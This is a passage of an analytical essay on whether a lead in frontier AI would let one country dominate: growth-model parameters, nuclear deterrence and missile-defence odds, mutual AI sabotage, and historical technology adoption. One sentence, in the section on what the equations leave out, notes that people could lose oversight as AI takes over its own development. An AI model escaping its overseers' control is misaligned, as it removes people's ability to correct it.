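About 78% of the runs with positive feedback reach a 100-fold gap, compared with 5% of the runs with negative feedback. These are shares of model runs, not real-world probabilities, but readers can combine them with their own estimate of how likely positive feedback is. Someone who accepts the rest of the model should expect a 100-fold gap about 13% of the time if they give positive feedback a 10% chance, and 71% of the time if they give it a 90% chance. Sytsma's overall figure of about half follows from a 62.5% chance of positive feedback, which he never offered as a forecast.

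Other ranges favour divergence too. Sytsma says that the effects of deployment on learning, and of technology on deployment, have no empirical precedent, so he lets both vary from 0 to 1. Each averages 0.5, which is far stronger than the forces that close the gaps. If hardware were always plentiful, these ranges would make the lead grow in about 86% of runs even when technology feedback was negative. In the simulations, where hardware does run short, the lead grows in about 44% of runs with negative feedback.

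The upper limit of 0.5 for a depends on several assumptions. Sytsma starts from *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), whose estimates imply that software progress doubles the effective value of a given amount of compute about every six months, a logarithmic growth rate of 1.4 a year. He supposes that automated AI research makes the leader's progress four times as fast, adding 4.2 a year. He also assumes that half of this extra growth matters for the wider economy and that a quarter of that half survives copying, which gives 0.53, rounded down to 0.5. If only a tenth survived copying, the limit would be about 0.2.

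This calculation also mixes two kinds of growth. A fixed speed-up adds the same amount to the logarithmic gap each year, whereas the parameter *a* multiplies the existing gap. The two match only when the gap equals 1, meaning the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. The model understates the effect of a given speed-up when the gap is smaller than this and overstates it when the gap is larger.

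### The sign of technology feedback

The outcome depends largely on one parameter, a, whose sign is unknown. It represents the feedback from AI to research that remains after copying partly cancels it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the belief that automated research must widen any lead. This belief amounts to saying that a is positive.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, discuss r, the returns to research effort. Once AI research is fully automated, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if r is below 1. They cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI, which would make progress ten times as fast within about 18 months if no other bottleneck appeared. But *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum,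 finds that the plausible range for r includes values above and below 1, and that the available measures of research inputs and outputs are very imperfect. Chan and colleagues also judge that productivity gains so far have not reached the level an intelligence explosion would require.

Sytsma leaves out the possibility that a shortage of compute could keep the feedback weak. For simplicity, he lets hardware limit what a bloc learns from deployment but not how fast its AI improves itself. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses data on four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024 and finds that the answer depends heavily on how research is modeled. If progress requires ever larger experiments, more researchers achieve little without more chips. In that case *a* would fall whenever hardware became scarce, and denying chips to the leader would work much better than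 Sytsma's table suggests.

Even a value of r well above 1 would not determine the sign of a, because r does not include copying. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models research and copying separately. The follower advances through its own research and also gains knowledge from the leader in proportion to the gap between them. Gan calibrates the model to a scenario in which the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped, since there is less left to copy as the gap closes. To fit those numbers, copying has to provide 81% of the follower's initial progress and close about a tenth of the gap every month. The fastest convergence in Sytsma's range closes about a quarter of the gap in a year. Gan's figures come from a scenario rather than measurements, but they show how much faster copying might be than Sytsma allows.

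Recent events do not settle the matter either. In July 2026, NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported that the best open Chinese models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025. By November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* put the gap at six months or more, possibly nine. Even if the lag in months stays steady, the gap in capability can widen, as with Kokotajlo's two cars.

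The model supports part of what Amadori and colleagues claim. Anyone who knew the sign of a would know a great deal about how the competition was likely to end. But they name a different factor, access to the best AI. The leader starts with a technological advantage in practically all 4,000 runs, including the 21% in which its lead fades. The outcome depends mainly on how strongly a technological lead reinforces itself and how well the leader can keep its discoveries from its rival, and having the best model determines neither. Another exception is the 82 runs that reached a 100-fold gap without self-reinforcing technology, in which a bloc became dominant mostly by investing its income in hardware.

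### What the equations leave out

Sytsma keeps every parameter constant and makes each effect proportional to its cause. If a is 0.5, the technology gap grows about 22,000-fold over 20 years from its own feedback alone, so a leader whose technology was initially 10% better would end up ahead by a factor with more than 900 digits. Such runs can show that a lead grows, but the values they give for later years are impossible. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, a runaway lead would level off, though at a very large size.

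He also assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly, so the supply of workers never limits what an economy produces. An earlier RAND report by Sytsma, *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (2025), suggests how much this assumption matters. In it, an economy where AI can replace human workers entirely grows on average 3.8 percentage points faster each year than one where AI is only a tool for them. Sytsma presents this difference as an upper bound.

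He relaxes the assumption in an appendix to the newer report. If AI already supplies as much effective labour as people do, 10% more AI adds only about 5% to total labour, and every loop that runs through deployment is roughly half as strong. The flywheel illustration would still diverge, but a lead near the threshold would fade. If Narayanan is right that people will remain the bottleneck, the feedback could stay weak for much longer.

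The model has only two blocs, so third countries cannot side with the follower, sell it chips or pool their research with it. Nobody responds to the leader's rise except through interventions that Sytsma adds by hand. He also assumes that AI systems reliably do what their operators want. This assumption matters most in the runs where a is large. Chan and colleagues warn that people could lose the opportunity and the expertise to oversee AI as it takes over its own development, so the bloc whose lead grows fastest may also be the most likely to lose control of its AI.

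The model also leaves out war, including the attack by a losing follower that Amadori and colleagues consider. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the mere expectation of an overwhelming and enduring first-mover advantage could drive an all-out race that endangers the United States. Sytsma says that an economic advantage does not by itself let the leader coerce anyone, and that its political effects depend on institutions, strategic choices and deterrence. The American economy is hundreds of times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States has not been able to make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons.

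## Whether an AI lead could overcome nuclear deterrence

North Korea can refuse American demands because it could answer an invasion with nuclear weapons. Russia and China have far larger arsenals, so a country that tried to use a lead in AI to control either of them would face the same obstacle. A nuclear-armed country can refuse anything it considers worse than the risk of nuclear war, however poor it becomes and however outclassed its army is. Nuclear-armed rivals are therefore the hardest test of the claim that frontier AI decides great-power competition.

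The political scientist James Fearon explains this veto in a RAND collection, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues 2025). Before nuclear weapons, a state's ability to defend itself depended on the size of its forces, and therefore on its population, wealth and allies. A nuclear state can destroy its enemy's cities before defeating its army. Fearon compares the older kind of conflict to a wrestling match and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weak state can win the auction if it cares more about the prize. North Korea's population is only 7% of America's, but Kim Jong Un plausibly cares more about staying in power than any foreign government cares about removing him.

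### What a disarming attack would have to achieve

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, which is a state's ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still respond with a devastating one. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy, who wrote about AI and deterrence for *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, described three ways to remove that capability. An attacker could destroy all of the other state's nuclear weapons before it launches them, cut the links between its leaders and their forces, or intercept the weapons it launches in retaliation.

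Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. An attacker would have to find them all and destroy them at about the same time. Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks that move between hiding places. AI is better suited to finding these than to finding submarines, because much of the work is recognising patterns in images and signals. Intelligence agencies already collect these faster than their analysts can read them.

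Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to threaten command systems, and the hardest to assess. But disabling those systems may not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may tell the commander to strike back if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to trigger retaliation automatically if the country's leaders were dead.

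The remaining task is to stop the warheads in flight. A missile takes less than 30 minutes to travel between the United States and Russia or China, and in that time the defence has to tell real warheads from cheap decoys. It also has to be almost perfect, because a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. Suppose one submarine escapes and fires all 200, and the defence has a 99% chance of stopping each one, independently. The chance that it stops them all is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the chance that at least one arrives is about 87%.

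| Chance of stopping each warhead | Average number that arrive | Chance that at least one arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | almost 100% |
| 0.99 | 2 | 87% |
| 0.999 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 0.9999 | 0.02 | 2% |

Real interceptions would not be independent, so a calculation that assumes they are could overstate or understate the chance that a warhead gets through. All the interceptors might share the same software, which in the extreme case works perfectly 99% of the time and fails completely 1% of the time. The chance that any warhead arrives is then only 1%, but if one does, all 200 do. Interceptors can also run out. A defence with 198 perfect interceptors gives each of the 200 warheads a 99% chance of being stopped, but exactly two always get through. An average of two warheads arrive in both cases, but the chance that at least one arrives is 1% in the first and 100% in the second.

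A leader would also have to trust the estimate. Suppose advisers see a 90% chance that the figure is 0.9999 and a 10% chance that it is only 0.99. The chance that at least one warhead arrives is then about 10%, five times the chance given in the table for 0.9999, and most of it comes from the possibility that the figure is 0.99. Nobody can rehearse a disarming strike against a real enemy. Fearon doubts that even a very advanced AI could reliably estimate the odds of success when thousands of untested steps have to work together.

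Experts disagree about whether a disarming strike has to destroy every weapon. On the classic view of mutual assured destruction, destroying 90% of Russia's arsenal would achieve little, because the remaining 10% could still devastate the United States. American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", on the grounds that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. On this second view, better AI could make threats more credible long before it made a disarming strike safe. How much damage a government would accept is a political judgement that would vary with the leader and the stakes.

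### Whether AI could make such an attack affordable

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that an AI lead could break deterrence. In this account, nuclear arsenals have been safe mostly because countering them costs too much. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender has to spend ten times as much as the attacker. But aerospace manufacturing involves a lot of engineering and paperwork, which AI could automate. If interceptors cost $100,000 and missiles still cost $1 million, the side with better AI could afford to build a shield. The same savings would pay for more satellites and underwater drones to search for launchers and submarines.

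Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. That would bring the $10 million interceptor down to $1 million, the price of the missile. Getting it to $100,000 would take a hundredfold cut.

Even a tenfold cut in costs is a lot to expect. Research and administration make up about 50% to 70% of spending at the two American launch companies that Pimpale examines. If AI did all of that work for nothing, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the cut would have to come from production and suppliers. Pimpale thinks component prices could fall a lot, since a device that measures which way a satellite is pointing can cost more than $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts.

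A sufficiently rich leader might not need a favourable ratio of interceptor costs to missile costs. A country with an economy 128 times as large as its rival's, as in Davidson's example, could pay ten times as much for each interceptor as the rival pays for each missile and still outspend it easily. But the United States' economy is already more than 128 times as large as North Korea's. According to Winter-Levy, a missile defence that American officials are discussing might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's.

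### What could preserve deterrence

The defender's countermeasures are often cheap and don't require equally good AI. A state can put netting over roads, build dummy launchers or play submarine recordings underwater. It can also disconnect its command systems from outside networks, which IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives as one reason even superintelligence would struggle to neutralise an arsenal. AI may also help the hiding side. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes the view of RAND's Edward Geist that AI could work as a "fog of war machine", making deception more effective instead of making the battlefield transparent.

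Even a perfect missile shield would not stop nuclear weapons delivered by other means. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences cannot stop, and Fearon thinks it is doing so partly because of American work on missile defence.

Fearon's case is much stronger for AI that improves existing sensors, weapons and factories than for AI that invents something nobody has thought of. He concedes that nothing could be done against an AI that controlled the minds of a country's leaders, but he thinks analysts can't discuss policy sensibly if they may assume any power consistent with physics. That is a fair complaint about method, but it doesn't show that superintelligence would lack such powers.

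Much therefore depends on timing. Winter-Levy compares how fast AI progress becomes a military advantage with how fast the threatened state adapts. If the advantage comes first, that state is vulnerable until it adapts. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the United States was sometimes good at tracking Soviet submarines, though never good enough for a disarming strike. Rivals would notice an attempt to fill the oceans with sensors and would have years to respond, but they might not notice that American analysts had acquired a much better AI for reading existing data.

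Both interviewees accept that a very rapid burst of AI progress could change their conclusion. They still expect governments to move more slowly than the technology, because armed forces have to test new systems and rewrite their plans. A president would also have to trust that an AI had found every Chinese weapon, and be willing to fire hundreds of nuclear weapons on that basis. The United States did not launch such an attack during its atomic monopoly of 1945–49.

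Successful countermeasures could still make the world more dangerous. A government that fears for its command system may let officers further down the chain launch weapons, and missile trucks that drive faster to avoid detection have more accidents. A commentary from LawAI argues that the winner of the AI race will not rule the world if AI leaves deterrence intact, and that if AI threatens deterrence, rival states will take great risks to preserve it, whoever is ahead.

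### Going around the deterrent

A country that leads in AI might not need to defeat a rival's nuclear weapons, because it could put pressure on the rival through trade, cyberattacks or propaganda without giving it a reason to launch them. Winter-Levy accepts that new forms of competition might bypass nuclear weapons, but notes that governments have had very mixed results using such methods against nuclear states.

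North Korea shows only that a weak nuclear state can hold on to what it values most. No government would start a nuclear war over a lost export market, but a long series of such losses could leave it with little influence abroad. Fearon thinks the first country to use advanced AI well on the battlefield might take marginal territory from a nuclear rival, if the rival did not care enough to escalate. The country leading in AI could also gain control over the many countries that have no nuclear weapons and no reliable protector. If Davidson is right that a leading country could claim most of the solar system's resources, its rivals would have to decide which of its rocket launches justified threatening nuclear war.

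A state could use AI propaganda to weaken a rival's will to retaliate, without disabling its weapons. Fearon considers it fanciful that an AI could quickly persuade a large majority of a country to support whatever the AI's owner wanted. He expects such propaganda to spread distrust and division, which might make the rival less effective but not obedient.

Nuclear weapons weaken the claim that a lead in AI would give a state control over its rivals, but they do much less to protect a rival's share of the world economy or its place in world politics. A nuclear-armed state could therefore lose most of what great powers compete over, even if no rival could conquer it.

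### Why a lagging power might attack first

Amadori and colleagues predict that countries facing defeat in the race may attack the leader's AI program. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes using the threat of such attacks to maintain stability, in a scheme called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If any state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with covert interference and cyberattacks and escalating to missile strikes on data centres if necessary. Because every state would expect this, none would try.

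Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) takes its name from mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, states threaten to disable a rival's AI project before it succeeds, whereas under nuclear deterrence they threaten to punish an attack afterwards. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage can therefore deter even if nobody can prove who did it. They want governments to tell each other which activities would provoke sabotage, to allow inspections, and to avoid defending their AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as a step towards war. Their clearest red line is the point at which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own.

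Rivals may not be able to tell when a country reaches that line. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold points out that spies can count chips and data centres, but much progress comes from better algorithms, which are harder to observe. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025 even though the United States had been watching Chinese AI for years. A government might miss a real breakthrough, or it might see a rival stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and attack for no reason. More spying may not reduce tensions either, because the secrets that reveal a rival's progress can also help the spy's own country catch up.

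The red line is hard to define as well as hard to observe. OpenAI's agents already complete some research tasks on their own but seldom plan the research. A Chinese analyst would have to decide how much more of the work the agents could do before the research counted as autonomous, relying largely on what American companies chose to publish.

Analysts also disagree about whether there would be time to react. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months or years between fully automated research and superintelligence. IAPS likewise thinks a transition of that length would probably let China notice and respond, though an unexpected jump might not. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks the transition might take only days or weeks, so the warning would come too late. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* bases deterrence on a level of AI progress that other countries can detect and stop in time,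 but it is not clear that such a level exists.

A second group of criticisms, including Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, concerns sabotage itself. Current AI projects do look vulnerable, since they need enormous data centres that are hard to hide, and many laboratories have poor security. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that sabotage would slow AI development without permanently stopping it. The threat of sabotage may not change the leader's choice either. Iskander Rehman and his RAND colleagues observe that a state would lose about as much by giving up its AI program as by having it sabotaged. It might as well continue and hope that the sabotage fails.

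Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the scheme can be useful without stopping the program, because the leader would have to spend money on protection instead of research and might avoid the most provocative methods. This is plausible, but it is much less than the scheme originally promised. A delay of a few months would matter only if governments used it to reach an agreement or if the laggard used it to catch up.

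The third worry is escalation. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects become resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes will remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Frelinger and Mueller nevertheless recommend making the American AI industry more resilient, because an enemy has less reason to attack something it cannot easily disable. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr also prefers resilience, combined with mutual restraint and assurance, to threats of preventive war. Protection could therefore discourage an attack or make it more violent, depending on how determined the attacker is.

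Hendrycks and Khoja rightly object that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They suggest that a country with a weak AI sector, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models. But MAIM makes things safer only if governments are willing to leave their most valuable projects exposed and trust each other to attack only for the agreed reasons.

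### The attacker's beliefs

A simple calculation shows why the state of AI is not enough to predict such an attack. Let q be the lagging state's estimate of the chance that its rival will soon dominate it, and s the chance that an attack would prevent this. Let D be the harm it expects from domination and W the harm it expects from the war that an attack would start. Attacking looks better than waiting if

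qsD > W

Suppose s is 0.5, D is 100 and W is 20. The state attacks if it estimates q at above 40%. Two governments could look at the same rival with the same AI, estimate q at 30% and 50%, and make opposite decisions.

The value of q depends partly on how good the rival's AI is, and partly on what the government can see and whether it thinks its own nuclear weapons would still protect it. Leaders who are confident in their second-strike capability have much less reason to fear domination, but if they expect to lose that capability soon, they have a reason to attack while it still shields them from retaliation. In an article published by the World Economic Forum (2018), Geist similarly warned that new AI capabilities might make people think they would lose if they hesitated, even if the capabilities did not work.

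A government that falls behind may also see better options than war. In the RAND collection, Karl Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the United States reach advanced AI first, then steal the results and put them to better use. In that case, attacking the laboratories would destroy something China hoped to copy. China's leaders might also doubt that Washington could control what an American company had built.

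Analysts disagree about whether better visibility makes war more or less likely. Amadori and colleagues expect predictable progress to increase the danger. Arnold expects poor visibility to increase it, because each side may strike first for fear that the other is about to attack. Sarah Kreps also considers prolonged uncertainty the main danger and argues that a faster, more transparent race could be safer. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, thinks that speed itself makes disaster more likely.

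People considering the same events also reach different conclusions depending on what they believe about AI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants advised the American government on how to respond to the arrival of AGI. Those who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing the government's normal procedures.

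## What past industrial revolutions show about leading and adopting

Nuclear weapons cannot stop a country from falling behind economically, so it matters how countries have gained economic primacy in the past. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that it went to the countries that used new technologies most widely, rather than to those that invented them. If inventors usually gained it, a lead in frontier AI would be very valuable even without conquest. Ding told ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, that he had searched past industrial revolutions for lessons about AI and kept finding evidence against the usual explanation, which credits invention.

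### Two explanations of economic primacy

The usual explanation of how countries rise is leading-sector theory. In the political scientist Daniel Drezner's summary, which appears in the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, great powers became hegemons by nearly monopolising innovation in a few new industries. The pioneer sells things that nobody else can make. Its new industries grow much faster than the old ones, and the profits pay for further research and eventually for armies and influence. The advantage comes early and lasts only until rivals learn to make the same things. A government that believes this will fund elite scientists, support its leading firms and try to stop their secrets from leaking abroad.

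Ding's account centres on general-purpose technologies instead. In an interview with The Wire China, he described three characteristics of these technologies: they keep improving, they have many uses, and they reach their full effect only when other technologies change as well. Electricity is the standard example. A steam-powered factory had one central engine that turned every machine through shafts and belts. Electricity made such a factory much more productive only after someone had built generating stations and the owner had rearranged the factory so that each machine had its own power.

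Ding told Schneider, in *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, that revolutionary technologies have often taken four or five decades to have the effect people expected. The gains go to the country whose ordinary firms adopt fastest, and he thinks those firms depend mainly on "skill infrastructure", meaning education and training that produce many competent engineers. Higher productivity then makes that country the leading economy, and it converts its economic power into military and diplomatic strength. Ding calls economic power the most fungible kind of power, so this conversion is open to Baldwin's objection that people exaggerate how readily one kind of power turns into another.

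Wide adoption of a technology could raise national productivity more than a fast-improving new industry does. A sector's contribution to national productivity growth is roughly its share of the economy times its own productivity growth. If a new industry makes up 3% of output and its productivity rises by 10% a year, it adds 0.3 percentage points. A technology that raises productivity by only 0.5% a year, but in 80% of the economy, adds 0.4 points.

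### Britain, the United States and Japan

The first industrial revolution, from about 1780 to 1840, made Britain more productive than rivals such as France and the Netherlands. Leading-sector theorists credit cotton textiles, a spectacular new industry. Ding gives more weight to the slow spread of iron machinery through the rest of the economy. He thinks Britain's real advantage was the technical literacy of the many mechanics and machinists who could install and adapt the new machines, rather than inventors like James Watt. Mechanics' institutes taught some of these workers in evening lectures.

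Both theories predict British success, since Britain led in both cotton and mechanisation. In this case, we can tell the theories apart only by when the gains came and which industries produced them.

The second industrial revolution, from 1870 to 1914, is a better test because different countries led in invention and in adoption. Germany had outstanding scientists and dominated the chemical industry, yet the United States overtook Britain as the largest and most efficient economy. Ding attributes this to machine tools and interchangeable parts, which American manufacturers used to make sewing machines, bicycles and many other products. Land-grant universities across the country trained practical mechanical engineers, and manufacturers had closer links with researchers than their European competitors. The United States was often not the inventor, even in the industries that made its economy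 dominant. It produced less than a third of the relevant innovations in steel, electricity, chemicals and automobiles, according to a line from the New Yorker on Princeton University Press's website.

In the third case, Japan won large shares of the world market in consumer electronics and important semiconductor components, and many Americans in the 1980s expected it to overtake them. According to Ding, Japan reached about 90% of the American level of total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined), but stalled in the 1990s. Outside electronics, American firms adopted computers faster than Japanese ones. Ding traces the difference largely to the training of software engineers. American universities were decentralised enough to set up computer science courses quickly and attracted many foreign students, while Japan concentrated training in a few centres of excellence.

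The Soviet Union fits the same pattern, though it is not one of Ding's three main cases. It did well in research spending and in the number of scientists with doctorates, and it launched the first satellite. But according to a 1969 CIA report that Ding cites, its planned economy lacked quick, natural ways for inventions to spread. It also never computerised on a large scale.

Ding also tested part of the theory statistically, using a larger sample of countries to examine whether those with better training for software engineers made more use of computers. Drezner accepts that the quantitative evidence supports the thesis. But this test covers only the link between training and adoption, so the claim that adoption makes a country a great power still rests on the historical cases.

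### Ding's view of China

China looks strong on the measures that leading-sector theorists watch, such as research spending, scientific papers and patents. Ding ranks it much lower on adoption, because it trails the United States in software engineering training, business use of new technology and the general spread of information technology. He concludes that the United States is better placed to train the engineers an AI economy needs.

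Ding therefore thinks the United States would gain more by helping small firms and less famous universities use AI than by concentrating, as American politicians do, on keeping inventions from leaking to China. He also considers it self-destructive to turn away Chinese students, who add to the American supply of AI engineers. *Tomorrow's Electricity*, Chris Wellisz's 2024 review for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, adds that Ding's argument implies no country can monopolise a technology like AI.

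If Ding is right, Amadori and colleagues have chosen the wrong factor. But his theory is also close to a single-factor model, since it explains two centuries of economic leadership largely by how well countries train ordinary engineers.

### What three cases can prove

The result in each case depends partly on how a historian classifies technologies. In the Asia Policy roundtable *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), Drezner lists electricity among the leading sectors of the second industrial revolution. Ding calls it a prototypical general-purpose technology. Someone who treats electricity as America's leading sector could claim the American rise as evidence for the older theory. The New Yorker's figure makes that claim hard to defend, because American firms did not come close to monopolising innovation in those industries.

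Drezner objects that Ding can identify general-purpose technologies only in hindsight, which makes the theory a poor guide to the future. Ding replies that researchers have begun to identify them earlier, for example by counting how many different kinds of patents use a technology's vocabulary. Such a count could show that AI is a general-purpose technology, but not which country will adopt it best.

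The institutions raise the same problem. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen want Ding to specify which kinds of training work before he looks at which countries succeeded. Ding concedes that the form of training has varied, from evening lectures to computer science degrees, but says its function has stayed the same. That is reasonable history, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because when a country adopts a technology quickly, a historian can nearly always find some institution that taught people to use it.

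David Kang gives a simpler explanation, that Japan had too few people to overtake the United States. Ding answers that Japan was a serious challenger, because in the early 1990s its GDP per person peaked at around 85% of the American figure and its total GDP reached 71%. But Ding also puts Japan's population at about half of America's, so 85% of American GDP per person would give Japan only about 43% of American GDP. The 85% and 71% figures must therefore use different methods of comparison, and the 71% probably reflects the very high value of the yen. In comparable prices, Japan never came close to matching American output, which supports Kang.

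Population does not explain why Japan's productivity also stopped catching up. Kang blames complacency and a failure to reform the economy, and Ding accepts that fiscal and monetary policy played a part. Japan also suffered a property and stock market crash at the start of the 1990s. Because these problems overlapped, nobody can say how much of the stall came from the slow adoption of computers.

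The disagreement about population matters more for China, which has four times as many people as the United States and could match total US output with a quarter of US output per person. Ding thinks great powers need efficiency as well as size, because a government with a huge population has to spend heavily on welfare and internal security. China's GDP is about 65% of America's, and the productivity gap is wider.

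Ding's account largely leaves out politics. Adoption creates losers, who may resist it. Ding does observe that the benefits of wide adoption are spread thinly over many people, while a subsidy to one industry goes to a few grateful winners, which helps explain why governments prefer to support leading sectors. Wei and Solingen also ask what happens when a country depends on foreign platforms and standards. Leaving this question open is a serious gap in the case of AI, because a firm that rents an American model can suddenly lose access to it, whereas a nineteenth-century factory that had bought an American machine tool could keep using it whatever the US government decided.

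### How long adoption has taken

Economists have measured how long new technologies took to reach different countries. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, found an average of 45 years between invention and adoption for 15 technologies in 166 countries. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), with 25 technologies and 139 countries, gives an average of 42. The newest estimates, by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, cover 31 technologies and give an average of 41 years, with enormous variation:

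| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag before it reached a country, in years |
|---|---|---|
| Spindles for cotton spinning | 1779 | 117 |
| Steel | 1855 | 66 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

These averages include many poor countries, so they are a weak guide to the lag between two great powers. Advanced economies typically adopted new technologies 20 to 80 years before the global average.

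The lags have clearly become shorter. If the long-run trend in Fink and colleagues' data continued, a technology invented in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, would take about eight years to reach an average country. If the trend for inventions since 1990 continued, it would take less than two years. But that trend comes from just three generations of mobile networks, each of which could use much of the equipment installed for the one before. Most AI users likewise rely on computers, phones and internet connections they already had.

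Faster access to a technology has not reliably brought equal use, however. Fink and colleagues also estimate how intensively countries use a technology once they have it, and find that developing economies reach only about half the intensity of advanced ones. Among technologies invented before 1990, the gap is wider for newer ones. It disappears for 4G, but the 4G data measure how many people live within range of a network, not how much they use it. The distinction between having access to AI and using it well therefore has precedents in earlier technologies.

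Adoption may be easier to forecast than invention. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that the countries that adopt one technology most widely tend to do the same with others. They also found that countries' use of technologies developed since 1925 converged three times as fast as their use of older ones. Someone who knew only how widely a country had adopted electricity and telephones could make a decent guess about its adoption of computers, but would have had much more trouble guessing which company would invent the next important machine.

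### How fast AI is spreading in 2026

Estimates of the share of firms using AI range from a quarter to nearly all, largely because surveys ask different people different questions. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares several estimates, including those of the consultancy McKinsey and the payments company Ramp. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports on another survey, of about 6,000 executives. The most representative figures for the United States come from a Census Bureau survey, reported in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

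| Survey | Share of firms using AI | What counts as use |
|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, 97 countries, May–June 2026 | Nearly 90% of respondents' organisations | Regular use in at least one business function |
| Yotzov and colleagues, four rich countries, November 2025–January 2026 | 69% | Use of any AI technology |
| Ramp, US customers, September 2026 | 55.9% | A payment for an AI product that month |
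| Census Bureau, US firms, September–October 2026 | 24.6% | Use in any business function in the past two weeks |

The Census figure counts every firm equally, regardless of size. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues found in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but that those firms accounted for 32% of employment.

Use is rising quickly. The Census figure was 17.3% in November 2025 and rose by more than seven percentage points in under a year. New technologies often spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again when only the most reluctant are left. If AI follows the standard (logistic) version of this S-shaped curve at last year's pace, half of American firms will be using it around the end of 2028, and 90% by the middle of 2033. That would be much faster than the four or five decades in Ding's historical cases. But the Census figure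 includes firms that used a chatbot just once in two weeks, and electricity would also seem to have spread quickly if factories with a single light bulb were counted as adopters.

Firms' own plans have predicted their AI use fairly well. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), about 9% of American firms at the start of 2025 planned to use AI within six months, and about that share were using it by the end of June. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 20% and 23% expected to use it within six months, slightly less than the share that used it in the autumn. Outside observers did worse. Business adoption rose again shortly after Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* reported that it had stopped growing. The Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025, so figures from before and after that date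 are not directly comparable.

The heaviest users of AI are countries that did not invent it. Microsoft estimates that 70.1% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates and 64.3% in Singapore used AI in the second quarter of 2026. The United States ranked 21st at 33.0%, and the world average was 18.8% (IT之家, *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%*, 2026). China's rate was 16.4% in the first quarter, about half the American rate (The Straits Times, *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says*, 2026).

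This agrees with Ding's ranking of the two powers, but it is weak evidence. Microsoft relies mainly on data from Windows computers and its own products, and it lacks consolidated data for China. China's population is also so much larger that it would have about twice as many users at half the American rate. And many people could use chatbots for things like recipes even if few firms had changed how they work.

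There is little sign yet of the economic gains that would decide Ding's contest. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026) reports that 89% of the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by an average of only 1.4% over the next three. They may have underestimated future gains, because they answered before the AI agents of late 2026 and used AI themselves for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

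### If AI does the work of adoption

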